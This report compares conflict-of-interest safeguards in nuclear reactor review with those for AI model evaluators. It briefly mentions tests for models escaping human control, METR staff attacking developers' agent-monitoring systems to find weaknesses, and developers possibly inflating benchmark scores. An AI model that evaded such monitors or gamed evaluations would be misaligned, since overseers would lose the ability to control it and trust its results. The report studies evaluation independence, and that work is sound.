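Some safeguards, such as repeating a calculation, test the work regardless of who did it. They matter most when the NRC has to use an expert with a conflict of interest, but they can also catch honest mistakes by experts without one.

### Doing the work twice

The most thorough check is to order the same study from two sources, as Hendrie's 1979 criteria allowed. The 2017 directive doesn't include duplication among its six reasons for using a laboratory, though a project manager could presumably still order a second study.

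If the first team chose favorable assumptions to please a developer, a second team with no such motive would probably choose different ones and get different results. But if both teams hoped for the developer's business, both might choose favorable assumptions. A second analysis also can't correct a badly chosen question. If the NRC never asks what happens when two particular valves fail together, neither analysis will cover that failure.

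A second full study roughly doubles the cost, so engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more often do a smaller check, building their own computer model of the reactor and comparing its results with the company's. The NRC explained in a 2021 strategy paper that engineers who have modeled a design know it well enough to ask for missing evidence. If their results differ from the company's, they can find out why and whether the difference affects safety.

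NRC engineers once had to rely on results that a company had selected from its own program. By 2001 they were getting working copies and running the programs themselves, according to *Issues Associated With Industry-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes* (2001), a report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent committee of safety experts. The committee welcomed the change, partly because the engineers could now check that a program did what its documentation described. It had also found algebra mistakes and misprinted textbook equations in the documentation itself, and every company's submission had at least some faults of this kind.

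Calculations by NRC staff are a good way to find careless work and inputs that favor the company. They protect less well against pressure on the NRC itself, because an engineer with a deadline may stop at the first result that agrees with the company's. They can also miss an error in the computer program if the NRC and the company use the same program.

### Why agreement can mislead

Engineers call these simulation programs codes. Suppose Larch Energy, the imaginary developer, wants to show that its fuel would stay below the safety limit of 1,200 degrees Celsius in an accident. The true peak would be 1,250 degrees, but nobody knows that. Larch uses a laboratory's code, in which a faulty equation makes every temperature 100 degrees too low. An NRC engineer builds a separate model of the reactor but runs it on the same code.

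| Calculation | Error from the code | Team's own error | Calculated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, laboratory's code | −100 | +5 | 1,155 |
| NRC, same code | −100 | −10 | 1,140 |
| NRC, unrelated code | +20 | −10 | 1,260 |

The first two answers differ by only 15 degrees and are both safely below the limit, but their agreement does not show that the code is accurate. Each answer is the true temperature plus the code's error plus the team's own error. Subtracting one from the other cancels the true temperature and the code's error, leaving only the difference between the teams' own errors, 5 − (−10) = 15. Adding ten more teams that use the same code would not reveal its error either.

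The unrelated code gives an answer more than 100 degrees higher, so the NRC would know that it had to find out which code was wrong.

Shared test data can have the same effect, even if the codes themselves are unrelated.

Something similar happened with RELAP, a family of codes that dates from the late 1960s at the Idaho laboratory site and has several later descendants. In 1972, during a public rulemaking on emergency cooling, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff defended the assumptions in RELAP3's momentum equation, which describes the forces on flowing water and steam. They also admitted that they had no adequate basis for judging the equivalent formulas in four reactor manufacturers' models.

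Two years later Novak Zuber, who worked for the Commission, reviewed RELAP4 and concluded that its momentum equation was wrong. Nobody corrected it because it seemed to have little effect on the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing after a large pipe break. That may have been reasonable for that type of accident, but engineers went on to use the codes for other questions. Some of the original doubtful equations were still in use in 2001. ACRS warned that the NRC would lose some of its independence if its code made the same basic assumptions as a company's.

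### The codes for new reactors

The NRC's older computer codes mostly simulate reactors cooled by water, while many new designs use molten salt, liquid metal or gas. They did not cover some effects, such as how a reactor's power changes when its metal parts expand. To fill these gaps, the NRC combined some of its codes with DOE's in a suite called BlueCRAB. *NRC Readiness for Advanced Reactor Independent Analysis* (Bajorek, 2024) describes BlueCRAB and the NRC's other codes for these designs.

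| Code | Whose code | What it models |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | DOE | Heat and coolant flow through the whole plant |
| Pronghorn, Nek5000 | DOE | Heat and flow in the core, and detailed fluid flow |
| Griffin | DOE | The chain reaction |
| BISON | DOE | Fuel behavior |
| Sockeye | DOE | Heat pipes, used in some very small reactors |
| MOOSE | DOE | Expansion of parts, and links between the other codes |
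| SCALE | NRC | Nuclear data and the radioactive contents of fuel |
| MELCOR | NRC | Severe accidents and the release of radioactive material |

Even the two NRC codes in the table come from DOE laboratories. Oak Ridge maintains SCALE, and Sandia has been adapting MELCOR to new fuels and coolants, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC's suite also includes its own TRACE, PARCS and FAST codes.

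The clearest example of a developer using related codes is Kairos Power, which is building salt-cooled reactors in Tennessee. Its accident analysis uses a code called KP-SAM, according to a safety evaluation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency approved the method for Kairos's test reactor on January 5, 2026, according to a letter from the company. Kairos's tests of its fuel code, KP-BISON, will form part of the case for licensing its Hermes 2 plant, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Judging by their names, both codes are Kairos's versions of the DOE codes.

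The NRC has prepared for such applications by using the DOE codes to model a salt-cooled reactor of the same general type. If the agency checked Kairos's results with SAM, it could be comparing two versions of one laboratory's code. That would still help find errors in the inputs or in Kairos's changes, but it might not reveal an old error in the code both versions share. MELCOR could provide a more independent check on some questions.

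### The case for sharing

The NRC's strategy paper argues that independence doesn't prevent the agency from using an applicant's code. The agency and the companies it licenses already use the same codes for many calculations of radiation doses. DOE's codes can also do things the NRC's can't, according to *DOE and NRC Collaborate on Advanced Reactor Codes to Accelerate Regulatory Review*, a page by NEAMS, the DOE program that develops those codes.

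Writing a separate code for every new type of reactor would be expensive, and a code that only the NRC used might have more undiscovered mistakes. ACRS pointed out in 2001 that users of widely available fluid-flow programs find and report errors, while proprietary nuclear codes get less scrutiny. A shared code also makes disagreements easier to trace, since they usually come from differences in the inputs.

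One of the NRC's remedies is to build its own input model, but as the Larch example shows, this catches only mistakes in the inputs. Another is to vary the uncertain inputs to see how close the results come to a safety limit, or whether a small change makes them much worse. That would help if Larch's calculated margin were small. But if the NRC's results ranged from 1,110 to 1,190 degrees, every run would still look safe because every run would contain the same 100-degree error.

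To test better for that kind of error, ACRS suggested varying the equations too. Engineers could try different forms of the momentum equation, or double and halve the doubtful terms, and see whether the answer changed much.

The best remedy is an experiment, because a measurement doesn't depend on anyone's equations. However, the agency gets some of its test data from the applicant, as Bajorek acknowledged, so it also needs to see the unfavorable results. ACRS had reviewed codes whose developers compared them with only a few of the results from a test facility and didn't explain why they left out the others.

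A good match with one test isn't enough, because two errors may cancel in the test but not in a real accident. ACRS described one experiment that engineers could reproduce accurately only by changing the assumed friction between steam and water by a factor of five.

Developers of new reactors have far fewer experiments to check their codes against. In June 2026, ACRS's vice chairman, Dave Petti, told the commissioners that an established company had checked its physics code against 100 or 200 cases and matched them all within 2 percent. A developer of an advanced reactor had "three and a half" cases, according to NRC's transcript, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026). Measurements that DOE shares from its pilot reactors could therefore be especially valuable.

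### Peer review and publication

Peer reviewers usually question a study's methods without repeating its calculations. They can catch an unsupported assumption or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but they can't easily notice a test result that the researchers left out. In a small field, the reviewers may also have used the same code as the researchers for years.

Publication allows review by critics whom neither the NRC nor the contractor chose. ACRS thought companies would make far fewer of the mistakes it had found if they prepared their documentation for open publication. But companies want to protect trade secrets, and the NRC has reasons to control what its contractors publish.

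Under a standard clause in the NRC's acquisition regulation, contractors may publish their research in journals but should "minimize conclusions and/or recommendations which may have regulatory implications." They must send the agency a copy first. The NRC can delay or block a paper if it contains information that needs the commissioners' approval, that they haven't ruled on, or that they have rejected. If the NRC disagrees with a paper for any other reason, it can make the contractor remove the agency's name and pay the publication costs.

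An agency can reasonably object to a consultant announcing its decisions, but the clause gives the NRC the most control over the findings that could embarrass it. The Atomic Energy Commission misused that sort of control when it tried to keep the Idaho cooling tests secret. Publication under these terms is more likely to expose a contractor's bias than the NRC's.

### The committee of safety experts

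Congress gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) its legal status in 1957, soon after the Atomic Energy Commission hid the committee's warning about Fermi 1. Its part-time members review certain reactor applications and advise the NRC's commissioners separately from the agency's staff. They can challenge an optimistic developer or notice a problem that falls between two staff specialties.

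The NRC doesn't have to follow the advice of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). "We are not a gate that you have to go through," the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, told the commissioners in June. Petti described a developer of a new technology that wanted to depart from accepted safety criteria without operating experience to justify it. The ACRS had serious concerns, but the NRC's staff disagreed with the committee. The developer had also marked its criteria as entirely proprietary, which makes public discussion difficult.

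After the president's 2025 order on reforming the NRC, the committee narrowed its reviews to focus on features that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy," as ACRS (2026) explained in a letter on lessons from recent applications. Members still consider how familiar features contribute to safety, but they don't normally challenge the technical details again. This saves time and probably directs their attention to most of the real unknowns. But RELAP's momentum equation was a familiar feature, and a review focused on new ones could easily have missed it.

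The committee also draws on the same small group of experts as everyone else. Argonne, a DOE laboratory, trained members on liquid-metal reactors before they reviewed TerraPower's plant in Wyoming. Petti told the commissioners that he worried less than others about TRISO, a fuel made of tiny coated particles, because he had worked on it. He may well be right, and a committee of outsiders would understand much less. But ACRS is better placed to notice when one developer is too optimistic than when most of the field shares a mistaken belief.

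Its members may not always speak freely. The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group that supports nuclear power, alleged that they weakened a 2022 letter about a licensing rule because "the train has left the station." The group's *Former Nuclear Regulator Expresses Concerns with Preliminary 10 CFR Part 53* also notes that they removed language endorsing the rule, so they didn't simply give in to the staff. Outsiders could follow that debate, but would have found it harder to follow the closed meetings with staff that preceded a July 2026 letter on another proposed rule, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

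### Opponents and dissenters

The people asking questions at a public hearing may want the advice to be wrong, which gives them a reason to look for hidden interests and weak arguments that friendly reviewers might let pass. But they need money and their own experts, and they have to pick the right issue. Cross-examination at Shoreham could test a witness's reasons but not reveal an error that no one in the room suspected. The 1972 rulemaking put the government's doubts about the manufacturers' equations on record, yet two years later Zuber found that RELAP4's equation was wrong.

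A contractor's employees may know about a problem long before any outsider does. Under NRC regulations, they can submit a "differing professional view" if they disagree with the agency on a health or safety question connected with their work. Their employer must pass on every submission but doesn't have to endorse it. The NRC may pay for up to eight hours of writing. A panel reviews the submission, normally within about 30 days of receiving enough information, and the head of the NRC office responsible for the contract decides.

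This procedure is useful if the NRC is ignoring an expert's warning, though the official who decides the case may run the office that ignored it. It is less useful if a contractor's manager has softened a report to please a developer, because it covers disagreements with the NRC, and accusations of wrongdoing go to the NRC's Inspector General. Employees also can't use it anonymously. They can raise concerns in confidence through other NRC channels, but someone whose next job depends on the developer might still say nothing.

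The publication and dissent clauses apply to private contractors. The regulation does not cover the NRC's orders to DOE laboratories, so laboratory scientists would need similar terms in their own agreements.

### Has a second review changed a laboratory's answer?

No documented case has turned up in which a second review changed a national laboratory's conclusion. Some may well have gone unrecorded, because a laboratory that corrects a draft after a reviewer's comment has little reason to announce it. *Review of Advanced Reactor Computer Code Evaluations* (Furstenau, 2021) reports that in March 2021 the NRC revised two of its strategy papers on codes after ACRS reviewed them, but those were the staff's own plans. Zuber's review of RELAP4 comes closer because it identified an incorrect equation in a code from a government laboratory site, but the equation wasn't corrected at the time.

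## Who pays AI evaluators and what else they do for developers

AI evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. Some work for governments, some for AI developers and some for both. They depend on the companies they judge even more than the NRC's contractors do, because an unreleased model runs only on computers its developer controls, so outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test it. Governments test some models, but they also need the developers' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by developers or by testers they chose, which is slightly too strong given the government tests.

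### Taxpayers, donors and clients

Government evaluators have the simplest finances, since taxpayers pay for them. They include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on common testing methods (NAAIMES, 2026).

But the institutes get early access to models through voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The institutes also belong to departments that want their national AI industries to grow. In February 2025 the UK institute's parent department agreed with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services, and that July Anthropic began backing a research fund led by the institute. A British official who published a harsh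 report on Claude would be criticizing the product of a company that is a partner of the official's own department.

Nonprofit evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR, which studies whether companies could lose control of their AI agents, takes none. It is funded mostly by donations, including some from the UK institute, and has a small contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. It refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, who use tokens to measure and charge for the use of a model. METR doesn't give the value of these tokens in its account of its funding. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy many tokens itself, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

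METR also does unpaid work that helps developers. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and reported new weaknesses in March 2026. In October METR did the same for OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organization. METR also assesses how much risk the companies' agents pose, which depends partly on how well the monitors work. Like the laboratory team that reviews its own fuel model, METR may therefore be judging something it helped to improve.

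Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, is willing to sell evaluations to developers but had sold none by November 2026. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their staff. In 2025, 38 percent came from unrestricted donations by employees of two companies it might evaluate, with 6 percent from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees. The donors had no say over its findings, but some of them probably had a lot of their wealth in those companies.

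Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, takes the opposite view from METR. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price because evaluators in established industries get paid. It also has a commercial product, Watcher. A fee makes an evaluator less dependent on donors, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time.

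Donors who think AI may be catastrophic give the evaluators they fund some reason to find danger, the opposite of the bias that developers' money can cause. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund a great deal of work on AI risk. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the same ties, as well as staff moving between evaluators, charities and developers.

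Commercial firms have the widest range of other business. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture among its evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio. Less than a year earlier, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on it. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so it could easily pass a test of dependence and still have good reason to want Claude to sell.

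### DOE's laboratories as testers and partners

Only people with access to nuclear weapons secrets can fully judge whether an AI model contains too much information about them. Many of those people work at the DOE laboratories that also advise the NRC.

In November 2024, the institute that preceded CAISI set up an interagency task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its first members included DOE and ten of DOE's national laboratories, along with defense, homeland security and health agencies. When the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, the center's duties still included working with DOE on evaluations.

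NNSA, DOE's weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of signs that a nuclear conversation might be dangerous, which Anthropic used to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had been right 96 percent of the time in early tests on invented conversations, and that it was already running on some of Claude's real conversations.

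That was probably a good use of NNSA's knowledge, because an AI company couldn't lawfully have collected it alone. But if another agency asked NNSA whether Claude's nuclear safeguards were adequate, some of the people best able to answer would be those who helped design them.

The laboratories have other dealings with developers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at three weapons laboratories. That July, Lawrence Livermore made Claude available to about 10,000 of its staff. The Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, made such partnerships a DOE program. By December 18, DOE had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Accenture.

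DOE helps to test AI models, uses them and has a flagship program that depends on them. The worry with reactors is that a laboratory will be lenient with a paying customer, but with AI the laboratory is often the customer, and the developer may be contributing staff or technology to its research. A laboratory director who learned that a partner's model had failed a safety test would have to consider the effect on the thousands of scientists using it.

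Separating these roles should be easier for AI than for reactor fuel, however. The weapons specialists who test a model's nuclear knowledge can be different people from those who use it to design new materials, and the two groups don't need to share a hot cell. But they would still work under the same laboratory director and federal owner.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, announced a test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent.

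OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, without yet explaining who owned the problems or could see them. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI researchers. According to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch had told contributors to keep their problems off email and online editors to prevent leaks, but hadn't actively told them about OpenAI's role. The Decoder reported the post's claim that most contributors believed only Epoch would use their work.

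Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 of them, which Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

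The 50 held-back problems were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, described them as "unseen-by-OpenAI" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). This set was the main safeguard, but it wasn't finished when o3 got its headline score, as bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out by linking to a post from Epoch's Elliot Glazer. OpenAI was also going to receive the problems without the solutions.

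OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. It may well have kept to that, and nobody has shown otherwise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If it picks whichever version of a model scores best on problems it can see, the score will probably overstate how well that version handles new ones.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10 percent of the problems. The earlier score may still have been accurate, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Still, the difference shows why a buyer would want someone other than the seller to run the test.

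SAIC broke a promise to disclose its conflicts, whereas Epoch's contract barred it from publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Even an honest evaluator would have misled its readers by following that contract, for as long as OpenAI withheld permission. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically. It promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start in future, including for a harder set of problems that OpenAI had already ordered.

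### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026 had no hidden sponsor. The difficulty was that METR saw much more than it could publish.

Anthropic wanted outsiders to examine how much AI was speeding up its own AI research. A company whose models help build better models might soon move too fast for anyone to check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which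 METR used mostly to analyze the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The most direct evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The statistical margin was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

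Readers could follow that part of the argument, but not most of the rest. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

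That is a respectable reason, and arguably a safety reason. It would also suit a company preparing to sell shares, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR negotiated some protection, including the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

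Those terms were better than earlier ones in some ways. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The review was light and based on a single internal report, so there was less to hide. In METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, METR had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

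METR's use of its access is the best argument for accepting heavy redactions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) showed that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

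The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly twice the earlier rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

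METR had also criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that showed little about the overall risk (METR, 2026). If METR had only been trying to protect its access, it would probably have been less critical.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published two months before the November assessment, argues that METR is not, because it was too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could take back any authority it granted. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. METR's later criticism of Anthropic weakens the charge that these ties control its findings. It doesn't answer the point about authority,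 because METR could publish an awkward estimate but couldn't make Anthropic release the evidence behind it.

### What the evaluators' policies cover

One of the METR evaluators on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with the company about a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that METR's disclosures still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was correct because the question covered only current employment by the developer or a direct competitor.

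The form comes from AEF-1, a common standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, published on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so evaluators wrote the standard for judging their own independence. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on evaluators who work inside developers.

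| Policy | Developers' money | Staff with conflicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (published summary) | None, apart from free tokens | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | The value of the tokens |
| Transluce | Allowed, with yearly disclosure of its share of revenue | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it | Any limit on that share |
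| Apollo Research (published summary) | Market-rate fees that don't depend on the result, but no separate grants or investments | Recuses anyone with a financial interest | What each client pays, and sales of other products to clients |
| AEF-1 | The developer may not control the evaluator financially | Asks about current work for the developer or its direct competitors | Recent jobs and pending job offers |
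| The forum's letter | No pay that depends on the result, and no other significant business | Evaluators must disclose and reduce conflicts | How much business is significant |

Some of the gaps come from how terms are defined. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift. A gift from an engineer who left Anthropic last month with a fortune in its shares therefore wouldn't appear in the yearly figure. METR (2026) says its confidentiality rules cover its funding and its relationships with laboratories as well as secrets about models, so outsiders may not learn about every tie.

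AEF-1's narrow question about jobs is the easiest gap to fix. Bak-Coleman's other examples include a former OpenAI employee credited in METR's pilot study, which covered OpenAI, and a researcher who consulted for OpenAI before coauthoring a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models. Neither case shows that the work was biased. But scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years (48 months at one leading journal), and the NRC normally asks its laboratories about the past five years.

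AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which Bak-Coleman somewhat underrates. The duty works like the catch-all in the NRC's regulation, and the job talks evidently became public through METR's own disclosures. But a specific question is harder to overlook than a general duty, which depends on people recognizing their own conflicts.

The standard's rules on competitors are also too weak. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1. But the standard bans financial control only by the company under evaluation. A competitor could therefore control the evaluator, even though it could profit from a harsh report as much as the developer would from a favorable one.

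The forum's letter would rule out some arrangements that AEF-1 permits. Under the letter, an embedded evaluator shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, which seems to describe Accenture's work selling Claude. But the letter doesn't bind Accenture or Anthropic, and the developer still chooses which evaluators to let in.

A complete list of jobs, shares and fees would still leave out the evaluator's hope of being invited back. Even if METR turns down Anthropic's money, it needs Anthropic's permission to do another assessment like this one.

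## Nuclear conflict rules applied to AI evaluation contracts

Heron Labs is an imaginary AI evaluator with 30 employees, eight of whom specialize in hacking. Thistle AI, an imaginary developer, pays it $2 million a year to test models for hacking ability before release. On February 1, 2027, a government institute hires Heron for $500,000 to spend six months testing whether Thistle's newest model could help someone break into a power company's network. Over those six months, Thistle will pay Heron twice as much as the institute does.

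Under the NRC's rules for private contractors, the institute would probably have to turn Heron away. But a company needs an NRC license to run a commercial reactor, so it has to accept the agency's reviewers. The institute has no such power over Thistle, which provides early access voluntarily and can release its model whatever the institute thinks of it. Much of AI oversight also depends on voluntary cooperation. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that companies' public reports of AI incidents are "only based on their goodwill."

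### Disclosure and overlapping work

Disclosure takes the least work of the nuclear safeguards. Heron would tell the institute what it does for Thistle, for how long and for how much, and who at Thistle could confirm it. That might take a day or two. Getting permission is harder because Heron's contract might forbid it to name Thistle as a client, much as Epoch AI's contract kept it from publicly naming OpenAI. Before bidding for any government work, Heron would therefore need to negotiate the right to tell government customers about its clients.

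The NRC normally asks its laboratories about the past five years. Few AI evaluators have existed much longer than that, so the question would cover almost everything Heron has done. But it could miss free use of Thistle's models, a job offer to one of the eight specialists, or a promise of early access to the next model, so the institute would have to ask about each of these.

The institute would then have to decide whether the two jobs overlap. They plainly do, because Heron would do the same analysis for the government and the manufacturer. The NRC normally refuses such contracts.

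If Heron tested Thistle's models only for bad medical advice, the NRC's conflict test would probably allow the contract, because medicine and hacking are different subjects. That difference is less reassuring for an AI model than for a reactor part, because both evaluations concern the same product, and a report that the model is good at hacking could also delay its release to doctors. The NRC's inspection rule fits better, since it generally bars a contractor from any other work at the plant it is inspecting. If the institute treated the model as the plant, Heron couldn't do any other work on it for Thistle until the institute's tests were over.

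The type of work Heron did for Thistle also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some outside assessors check a developer's safety conclusions using different methods, while others add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. If Heron had helped run Thistle's tests and the institute then asked Heron whether those tests were good enough, Heron would be evaluating its own work.

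### A year without the developer's business

The NRC makes contractors that work at a plant wait a year before they do similar work for the plant's owner. An evaluator that has to use Thistle's computers is in much the same position. Under that rule, Heron would give up Thistle's hacking tests from February 1, 2027, until July 31, 2028, losing $3 million in revenue to earn $500,000.

No sensible AI evaluation firm would agree to these terms, which are harsher for it than they would be for an engineering firm. An engineering firm that can't work for one utility can approach many others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models.

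In return, the institute would get a report from people who couldn't expect a new contract from Thistle the following week, which is worth paying something for. But by July 2028 Thistle would probably have replaced the model more than once, and few people would still care what Heron had found. A six-month wait might give most of the protection and reduce the lost revenue to $2 million. The wait should last a fixed time rather than until Thistle's next release, because Thistle chooses the release date.

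### New clients and public reasons

Suppose Cobalt AI, another imaginary developer, calls Heron in May and wants a model tested the following week. The NRC's clause would require Heron to notify the institute at least 15 days before signing, and Cobalt might not wait. The clause has an exception for urgent work, but an evaluator could describe almost any pre-release test as urgent. The institute could instead ask for three working days' notice, if it had someone ready to reply that fast.

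The notice would be useful because Cobalt competes with Thistle and would benefit from a harsh report. It would also reveal a generous new offer from Thistle shortly before Heron's report was due.

The institute might want Heron despite the conflict. An NRC-style waiver would require it to explain publicly why the test was vital, whom else it had asked, and how it would keep the conflict from affecting the result. Its own engineers could, for instance, choose the hacking tasks and read the complete record of what the model did. Looking for a substitute could take much longer than writing this short explanation. The NRC's search for alternatives to the laboratories ran from August to December 1998, and a model could be out of date after that long.

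Thistle might also object to a public statement about its dealings with Heron. A utility in that position would have to accept the statement, but Thistle could stop cooperating. The institute should therefore write the publication of waivers into its access agreement with Thistle before it needs a waiver.

### Testing the model again

A second evaluation is in some ways easier for AI than for reactors, because it needs no hot cell and the same model can attempt the same task a thousand times. But Thistle would have to keep an exact copy of the tested version available. If the second evaluator tested a newer version and got a different result, it couldn't tell whether Heron's evaluation or the change in the model explained the difference.

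A small check might also reveal very little. Suppose Heron gives a model 40 hacking tasks and the model solves six, or 15 percent. With better tools and more attempts, it would have solved 12, or 30 percent. Heron hasn't lied, but it stopped trying too early. If a second evaluator tries harder on just eight of the tasks, it can expect the model to solve two or three, compared with one or two using Heron's methods, and that difference could easily be luck. Repeating all 40 tasks would make the gap much clearer, but could cost nearly another $500,000.

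The second evaluator could save money by borrowing Heron's software and prompts, but it would then probably get the same answer as Heron, just as two teams using the same faulty reactor code would.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The nuclear record doesn't show how much conflicts of interest bias advice, because the NRC's auditors read files and didn't compare the advice with the right answer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) made that comparison for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

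Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the pollution readings to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

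The researchers studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
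- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
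| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of soot and dust that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

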